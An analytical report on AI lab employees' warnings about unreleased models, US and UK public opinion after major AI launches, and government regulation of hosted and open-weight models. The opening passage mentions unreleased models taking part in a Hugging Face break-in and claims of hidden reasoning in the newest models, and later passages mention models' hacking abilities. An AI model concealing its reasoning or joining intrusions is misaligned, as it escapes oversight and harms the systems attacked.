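Outsiders can check only part of this account. It is public knowledge that unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The claims about hidden reasoning in the newest models, and about how many employees are worried, rest on the unnamed sources. LinkedIn put the companies' combined staff at about 16,000 in July, so two dozen sources would be around 0.15% of the staff, and some of them worked elsewhere. Their accounts show that there is a dispute,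 but not what most employees think.

In the replies Mills printed, neither company denied the account. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

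That last point is also a problem for employees who want to keep the models inside the company. If they succeeded, the public would be safer from misuse, but the dangers of internal use would remain. The companies would also have sole use of the most powerful AI, and outsiders would know even less about it. An employee who thinks a model cannot be controlled has a stronger reason to oppose training or running it than to oppose selling it.

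### Are the warnings futile?

The public warnings have mostly failed to stop anyone, but their supporters claim a less direct effect. In the Future of Life Institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the organisers of the March letter pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) partly agreed, crediting the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI.

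The organisers have an interest in this story, and much of it would probably have happened anyway. ChatGPT already had a vast audience before the letter appeared, and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the May statement came out, so his public response to it within days and his announcement in June of a summit on AI safety are weaker evidence of its influence than they seem. The warnings more likely sped up politicians' existing work than started it.

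Even where they influenced the agenda, the results fell short of what the signatories wanted. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the March letter, called companies' voluntary commitments to the White House "not nearly up to the task". By September he was placing his hopes in the British summit rather than a six-month pause.

In 2026 employees' warnings again reached politicians quickly. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that after Mills's article, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Testimony would be more useful than another open letter, because members of Congress could question the employees and ask the companies for records.

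### Are they publicity?

A company's warning that its product is dangerously powerful is also a claim about how capable the product is. Critics of the March letter accused its signatories of exaggerating what language models could do. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, instead accused them of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost the trust of the developers they needed to persuade. More recently, Jensen Huang of Nvidia called employees' fears a distraction, although he also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

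The suspicion is more reasonable when the speaker gives up nothing by issuing the warning. OpenAI gave up no revenue by endorsing a letter that asked the government to develop tools for later use. Coxon gave up his shares, and the unnamed employees who spoke to Mills presumably risked their jobs. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers play down their fears in the press to sound sensible.

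Anthropic listed existential risk to humanity in its share prospectus, but this is weak evidence of a publicity campaign, because investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk. In premarket trading on the day Mills's article appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time. The article may not have been the reason, but shareholders would have had little reason to welcome it, since a company cannot sell a model that its own staff think is too dangerous to release.

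## How major launches changed public awareness

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could talk to a language model. It passed 100 million monthly users within two months, a record for a web application, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023). Most people probably first encountered modern AI through products like ChatGPT rather than through researchers' warnings.

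A launch can affect whether people have heard of AI, whether they use it, how much they worry about it, and whether they want politicians to prioritize it. These don't necessarily change together. By the summer of 2023, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, but fewer than one in five had ever used ChatGPT.

### Hearing about ChatGPT and using it

Pew Research Center surveyed 10,701 US adults from 13 to 19 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. It found that 58% had heard of ChatGPT, most of them only "a little", and 14% had used it. Awareness rose with education, from 41% of people who had not gone beyond high school to about eight in ten of those with a postgraduate degree.

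The share of U.S. adults who had used ChatGPT rose to 18% that summer and 23% in 2024. By early 2025 it had reached 34%, and 79% had heard of ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) put use at 44% in February 2026, but the question had changed since the year before, so the size of the last increase is less certain.

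People also became more aware of AI in general, but over several years. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots was still rising well after ChatGPT's launch, from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026.

In the February 2026 survey, about three in ten people said chatbots were the first technology they associated with AI. About one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Nobody had asked this question in earlier surveys, but people in 2021 would almost certainly have answered differently. Some of the change in poll results about "AI" over the years may therefore come from people picturing a different technology.

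### The rise in concern

Since 2021 Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives all the results:

| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
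| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question was slightly different because it used the term "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included an explanation that they learn to do human tasks, such as recognising speech.

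The December 2022 survey began 12 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and concern had hardly changed. In March 2023, 42% of adults still hadn't heard of ChatGPT, and the share must have been larger in December. The December result is therefore best treated as a measure of opinion before most people knew about ChatGPT, not as evidence that it had no effect on people's feelings about AI.

Almost all of the increase came in the following eight months. Concern has since stayed between 50% and 52%, although use of ChatGPT has more than doubled. The rise from 50% to 52% between 2025 and 2026 may be due to chance. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, and if the 2025 survey's was similar, random sampling alone could produce a difference of up to about 2.5 points.

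Overall concern held steady, but it moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell every year, from 59% to 47%. Results for one age group in one year are less reliable because they come from fewer people, but a 12-point fall over three years is unlikely to be due to chance.

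### Use, news or warnings?

Personal experience with ChatGPT can explain only part of the 14-point rise in concern in 2023. Eighteen percent of adults had used the product. If nobody else had changed their minds, at least 14 of every 18 users, or 78%, would have had to become more concerned than excited.

The rise in concern among older people is even harder to explain by their use of ChatGPT. Among adults aged 65 and over, concern rose by 16 points, from 45% to 61%. Only 10% of this group had ever used ChatGPT even by early 2025, so most of those who were worried must have become so without trying it.

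News coverage is a more likely explanation, but the effect of new products is hard to separate from the effect of experts' warnings. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter and the statement on extinction came out. Most people who heard these warnings heard them from journalists, often in stories about the new products. Concern about jobs may also have contributed, since it was already one of Americans' main reasons for worrying about AI in 2021.

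A British survey offers indirect evidence that news coverage affects public attitudes. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that recall of stories about police data breaches in Northern Ireland peaked in 2023. Worry about data breaches rose in the same year. When the department asked people about data stories again in 2024, 52% of those who remembered seeing one could not remember what it was about. News might therefore change how people feel about a technology even if they quickly forget the details.

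A better way to measure a launch's effect is to take a survey that was under way at the time and compare the people who answered before the launch with those who answered after. Pew Research Center's March 2023 survey started one day before OpenAI released GPT-4, but one day of answers is a poor baseline. People who reply immediately may also differ from those who reply days later. A researcher could avoid this problem by surveying the same people before and after a launch and asking what they had read or used in between.

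Counting newspaper articles would help date a surge in AI coverage, but it wouldn't show that the coverage caused public concern about AI, because editors also publish more stories about AI when readers are already worried about it.

### Attitudes that predate ChatGPT

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to the possible minds of animals and machines, ran its first Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in November and December 2021. The survey of 1,232 US adults is one of the few detailed records of what the public thought about advanced AI before ChatGPT.

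By 2023, people saw AI as more of a threat. They were also more likely to think that AI systems have minds and to care about the systems' welfare. *Public opinion on AI safety* (2023) also reports that only 23% of US adults trusted AI companies.

Support for banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings, was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023, according to Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*. With about 1,200 people in each survey, chance could produce a difference of nearly four points, so this increase by itself is weak evidence of a change. More significantly, a majority already supported a ban a year before ChatGPT came out, so launches may have made people more worried, but they did not create the public's willingness to restrict AI.

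The survey also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of other events in 2022. Sentience Institute notes that Stable Diffusion came out that year and that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, suggested that current AI might be sentient. Lemoine's claim is an especially plausible reason for people to think more about AI's feelings.

### The British tracker

The British government started its own survey series in late 2021. It surveyed 4,320 adults online in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and 4,225 in August 2023. A smaller telephone survey covered people who rarely use the internet. CDEI, the government body then running the series, reported that awareness and knowledge of AI had increased between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. By August 2023, 54% felt able to explain AI partially and another 12% in detail, according to UKAuthority's *Survey shows most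 people neutral on impacts of AI*.

UKAuthority's *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI* reports that in 2023, 14% of people expected AI's effect on society to be positive, 25% expected it to be negative and 58% were neutral. In 2024 the figures were 43%, 33% and 20%. Almost two fifths of the population are unlikely to have given up a neutral view within a year. A change in the question, or in which answers counted as neutral, would be a simpler explanation. Taken alone, the 2024 results still show that optimists slightly outnumbered pessimists in Britain.

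In the 2024 tracker, about six in ten British adults said they had used a chatbot in the past three months. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 59% had used generative AI in the past three months. These similar figures don't show that use had stopped growing, because the surveys sampled people differently. The 2024 survey was online, whereas the new one invited people at randomly chosen addresses, offered paper forms and included 16- and 17-year-olds. The new survey is better at reaching people who seldom go online, who are also less likely to use AI.

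Awareness in Britain is at 97%, so future launches can't raise it much, but they could still change what people know. In the 2024 survey, seven in ten people said they knew little or nothing about how developers train AI systems.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some critics of the 2023 warnings argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

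Researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about catastrophic risks from AI, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was to do so within ten years, and how significant the effects would be.

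Reading headlines about catastrophe led people to rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the same headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points.

The main evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of predictions across the three experiments, so they adjusted their results to allow for some predictions appearing to succeed by luck. After the adjustment, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference small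 enough to be chance, and the results make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they read. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is odd if taken literally. Perhaps people find a catastrophe hard to picture, or give high scores to anything that sounds bad.

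These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people stop caring about present harms. However, they measured opinions immediately after reading, whereas real news coverage can continue for months. Survey respondents can also easily rate two problems highly, but legislators have limited time, and money spent studying one risk can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether the warnings distract regulators or funders.

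### Does familiarity make people more accepting?

People who use chatbots mostly find them helpful. In February 2026, 30% of all US adults said that chatbots improved their productivity, and 5% said they harmed it. Only 49% of adults used chatbots, so the 30% who reported a benefit were about six in ten users.

Approval of the tools doesn't necessarily extend to AI as a whole. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. People were less pessimistic about the effect on themselves, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

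Comparisons between groups don't show that familiarity leads consistently to either acceptance or concern:

| Group | Use of AI | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 27% of men and 20% of women use chatbots daily | 58% of men and 68% of women think AI is advancing too quickly |
| Asian adults | About 70% use chatbots, the highest share of any racial or ethnic group | 41% expect AI to affect them positively and 20% negatively |
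| Adults under 30 | More likely than older people to use ChatGPT | 48% expect a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over |

Frequent users are more positive in the first two rows and more negative in the third. These comparisons can't show whether using AI changes people's attitudes, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. Young adults may be more pessimistic because they have more of their working lives ahead of them. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

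It is even less clear whether familiarity increases support for regulation. The AIMS result suggests at most a small increase by 2023, from a high starting point. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026, but this doesn't measure support for regulation. Some may want stricter rules but doubt that the government will pass them, while others may expect it to write bad ones.

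Party politics seems to affect survey answers more than experience with AI does. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%, although the technology had changed in the same way for both groups.

### Concern and political priority

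People can worry about AI without wanting politicians to address it first. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The poll used the wording of the statement AI company leaders had signed in May. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The difference may come from who was surveyed or from the year between the surveys.

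Respondents can agree that something should be a priority without weighing it against other problems. Seventy per cent might say the same about pandemics, nuclear war and several other dangers. Pollsters learn more about political priorities by making people choose. When the British tracker asked in 2024 about the most pressing issues facing the country, 35% of adults named health. A voter who put health first could also have agreed with the statement on extinction, but would probably still have voted based on hospital waiting times.

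In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on public communication, so they have practical experience of the problem but also an interest in showing that better messages matter. A message that raises concern in a test may not change how people vote.

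Their advice fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people already considered immediate harms more likely. But a campaign about jobs might not win support for the measures that people worried about extinction want. A voter who fears unemployment could reasonably ask for retraining or welfare payments and have no opinion about whether a company should publish a model's weights.

### Opinion in 2026

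Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, eleven weeks before Pew Research Center's latest survey on concern about AI. Pew conducted the survey from 22 to 28 June, when Claude Fable 5 happened to be offline because of the US government's order. Overall concern was only two points higher than a year earlier, which suggests that news about AI's hacking abilities had not greatly alarmed the public.

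Worry about jobs is a more likely reason for the changes that did occur. In the June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Adults under 30, whose expectations about jobs had worsened most, also had the largest increase in overall concern since 2025, from 47% to 55%. By contrast, most people have no direct experience of a model that its developer offers only to selected companies, and they may see a hacking tool as a problem for specialists.

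The survey ended before the year's most alarming events. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. The huge audience for his posts doesn't show how many people believed his warning or wanted the government to act on it. The jump in 2023 took up to eight months to appear in the polls, so any comparable effect from the summer of 2026 might not show up until 2027.

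## How launches changed the law, and what the law can undo

Politicians alarmed by a new model can rarely pass a law before its successor appears. More often they amend a bill they are already debating, issue an order that the next government can cancel, or apply a law written for another purpose. Governments did all three after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### What ChatGPT added to the EU's AI Act

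The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set requirements for high-risk ones, such as choosing between job applicants. It had no rules for AI that can do many different tasks.

Member states had noticed this gap before ChatGPT's launch made it obvious. On 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, their ministers in the Council of the EU adopted a revised text that included a chapter on general-purpose AI. Officials must have drafted that text before the launch.

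| | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Council text, December 2022 | Final act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | AI systems with particular uses | Also general-purpose systems that someone might put to a high-risk use | Also general-purpose models themselves |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI | None specific | The high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
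| Extra duties for the most capable models | None | None | Testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft |

The European Parliament added rules for the models themselves in June 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. In the final act, a model counts as posing a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 calculations, unless the developer can show otherwise. ChatGPT helped replace a chapter that the Commission would have filled in later with direct duties for developers, though it probably didn't put general-purpose AI on the agenda.

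The AI boom also gave governments a reason to resist those duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral AI, founded five months after ChatGPT's launch. They lost, but developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models pose a systemic risk.

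The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch.

### China and the United States in 2023

China acted faster, partly because it had recent rules to build on. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules on AI-generated text, images and sound are dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August.

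Officials softened the rules in those four months. The draft required companies to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, which no developer of a language model can guarantee. The final version calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. The rules mainly concerned what Chinese users might read and did little to control which weights a company published for the rest of the world.

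In the United States, Congress held hearings but passed no general law on advanced models. Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful ones. In October President Biden instead signed an executive order that used a 1950 law on defence production to create a new reporting duty. A company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to inform the government and share the results of its safety tests. The White House also called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". Work on such standards had begun before ChatGPT, because Congress had ordered a framework for managing AI risks in a January 2021 law.

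President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Companies no longer had to report, but any weights they had published in the meantime stayed public.

### DeepSeek R1 and the turn towards open weights

DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order. Trump's party had promised during the election campaign to revoke it, so R1 can't have caused the revocation. A week later, investors noticed how capable the model was, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Trump said R1 was a wake-up call for American industry.

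Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI, but Congress did not pass it. R1 probably also strengthened the case for American open-weight models, since a free Chinese model was spreading around the world. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that encouraged developers to release such models. The administration already disliked regulation and had ordered the plan four days before Nvidia's shares fell, so R1 better explains the plan's support for open models than its general preference for less regulation.

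A week before R1 came out, Biden's officials had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not published weights. China's Commerce Ministry objected that the United States was misusing export controls and stretching the idea of national security, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in a regulation that also tightened control over Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

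### Mythos Preview and the American order of June 2026

Trump signed his own order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. He had been due to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the June order a scaled-back version of that draft, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two as nearly identical.

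Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. These provisions cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

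Mythos Preview is the most likely reason for the order's focus on hacking. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government on the approach for the previous ten weeks, which means the work began about two weeks after the model's announcement. But officials had already been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years, so the launch probably expanded an existing practice.

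The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a lasting system for review. A later government could make the review compulsory without inventing the tests. Companies also had reason to volunteer. The order ruled out compulsory licences under its own terms, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence for foreign access to Fable 5. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the review voluntary in name only because any company that refuses faces the threat of such controls. The September White House accord added more promises that nobody can enforce in court.

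American states have passed the binding rules that Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

These laws may not last in their present form. Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026). Pillsbury (2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress have circulated a draft bill that would temporarily block some of the laws, and that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

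### What governments can order a host to do

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order relied on the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. The authority objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not check users' ages and had suffered a data breach ten days earlier. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

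The authority then listed what OpenAI had to change. The company published more information about how it used data, gave people a form to object to their data being used in training, and asked users to confirm their age. It restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

Italy could act quickly because it had a law in force and OpenAI could switch off access by country. The order changed how OpenAI ran the product, but it did not remove what the model had already learned from Italians' data. Some users also bypassed the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians increased their use of tools that hide a user's location, and that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

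In January 2025 the same authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download R1's weights. The order could still serve its purpose, because a person who runs R1 at home sends no data to China, but an order meant to stop people from using the model would have failed.

Export controls are a less precise way to restrict a hosted model, because they depend on users' location or nationality rather than on what users do with the model. The June order against Fable 5 was a restriction on foreigners, but it led to a shutdown for everyone.

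The European Commission has the most general power to act after release. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first evaluate the model and open a dialogue with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. If a developer refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

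This power is strong for a hosted model, since the developer can block the model throughout the EU within hours. The Commission may hear of a model before its release, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold. But a developer can launch without waiting for approval, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

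### What they can order once weights are public

The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these to other people's copies. The Commission could still order the developer to take down its own download page and stop publishing new versions, and could fine it for refusing. California's legislature recognised this limit in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely, but only the copies they controlled.

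Governments can give more useful orders to the companies between the developer and the user. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that most people get a large model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies. A ban would make a dangerous model as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards. He compares people who call such a ban futile to opponents of gun control, who say it would leave only outlaws with guns.

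The comparison to guns is weaker than it looks because a gun owner can't make a thousand free copies of a gun. MacCarthy's other examples, pirated films and images of child abuse, are closer to model weights. Laws against them punish people who share the files and make the files harder to find, but have never removed every copy.

Some developers have also avoided relying on a central site. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, cites this example and notes that takedown requests work better for models that are very large or heavily used, because people usually run them in commercial data centres.

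A court in Brussels or Washington can't order a company in a third country to delete its copy of a model unless that company has staff, money or customers within the court's reach. MacCarthy would require every developer, foreign or domestic, to pass a safety review before selling in the American market. This might work on a Chinese company that wants American customers, but it can't affect someone who already has the files and sells nothing.

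Export-control law, which the United States used quickly against Fable 5, offers little help once a model's weights are public. American export rules generally don't cover published technology, and the Biden administration's rule on weights followed that principle. A government that wants to use export law to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before publication. In the United States, it might also face a free-speech challenge, since some courts treated computer code as speech in earlier disputes over encryption. Weights may be different, because nobody can read them as an argument or an explanation.

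### The American finding of 2024

Biden's order asked whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to particular models.

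NTIA based this advice on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. That seems fair to open developers, who would otherwise face restrictions for dangers that closed models or search engines also create. But NTIA acknowledged that waiting for evidence might mean getting proof of a dangerous ability only after someone had developed or released a model with it.

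Much of the evidence NTIA asked for now exists. It recommended measuring how long open models take to match closed ones, and the British and American testing institutes now publish such estimates. Its definition of a dangerous model covered models that enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws. In the Firefox experiments of autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks. This is much stronger evidence of marginal risk than anyone had in 2024, although closed models have similar abilities and the strongest predictions of harm have not come true.

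The government's ability to respond has not kept up. Trump revoked the order that had produced the report, and MacCarthy writes that the voluntary review of 2026 apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies campaigned to protect them. Officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. If the exclusion is as he describes, the government reviews only models that their developers can still withdraw, since nobody can recall open weights after release.

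### China's draft export controls

China may be the first country to restrict exports of its own developers' weights. Shen (2026) reported in July that analysts expected Beijing to reconsider its support for open weights as Chinese models approached Mythos's abilities. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

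The proposed bans cover AI tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the technologies that would need a licence, including tools for finding software flaws and the core technology of the largest models, such as their weights and source code. A model would qualify if it was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

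No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the Chinese threshold but twice the EU's. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition is the vaguest, because it could include rankings for safety, training efficiency or number of users, and the ministries don't name who would do the ranking.

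The draft is not a ban on open weights. Its effect depends on how people abroad get the model:

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer's app, website or API | Not a controlled export |
| Servers outside China | A controlled export, but with a possible automatic licence if a Chinese company owns and runs the data centre |
| Newly published weights | Possibly an automatic licence; what counts as an export is still unclear |
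| Weights that are already public | Exempt |

Developers therefore have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final, as ChinaTalk observes. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, nineteen days after the draft appeared. The release shows that a developer could still publish a model above the threshold, though it doesn't show that Moonshot was hurrying.

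The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk identifies a second motive, protecting Chinese intellectual property. The 2-trillion threshold fits that motive better, because a model's size is a poor measure of its ability to attack a power station. Less than two years earlier, the same ministry had condemned the United States for controlling model parameters.

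The public could comment on the changes until 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal. But one part became law on 16 October, and companies must now register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count licensing a model's weights to a foreign user as such a transfer. Under this rule, companies must notify the government of an export but do not need its approval.

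### Are the companies still acting voluntarily?

In November two of China's largest technology companies released models with weaker hacking skills. Tencent excluded material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing from Hy4's training data, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Tencent (2026) launched the model on 4 November and planned to publish the weights within days. It published them on 20 November under a licence that allows commercial use and modification, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

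Alibaba went further on 16 November. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company removed material meant to improve attack skills from the model's training data and kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so its weights would need an export licence under the draft, but foreigners can use the model through Alibaba's API without one. Hy4's main language component has 770 billion parameters, well below the threshold, though the draft might still cover the model through a top-ten ranking.

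Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg connect these changes and Moonshot's similar ones to the proposed export ban. The timing makes a direct link doubtful for the training data. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week after the draft appeared, and Tencent launched Hy4 less than three weeks after it, so both companies must have chosen most of their training data earlier. They may have expected the rules, or reacted to the summer's cyberattacks and to the same worries about misuse that had led Z.ai to delay GLM-5.3. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm.

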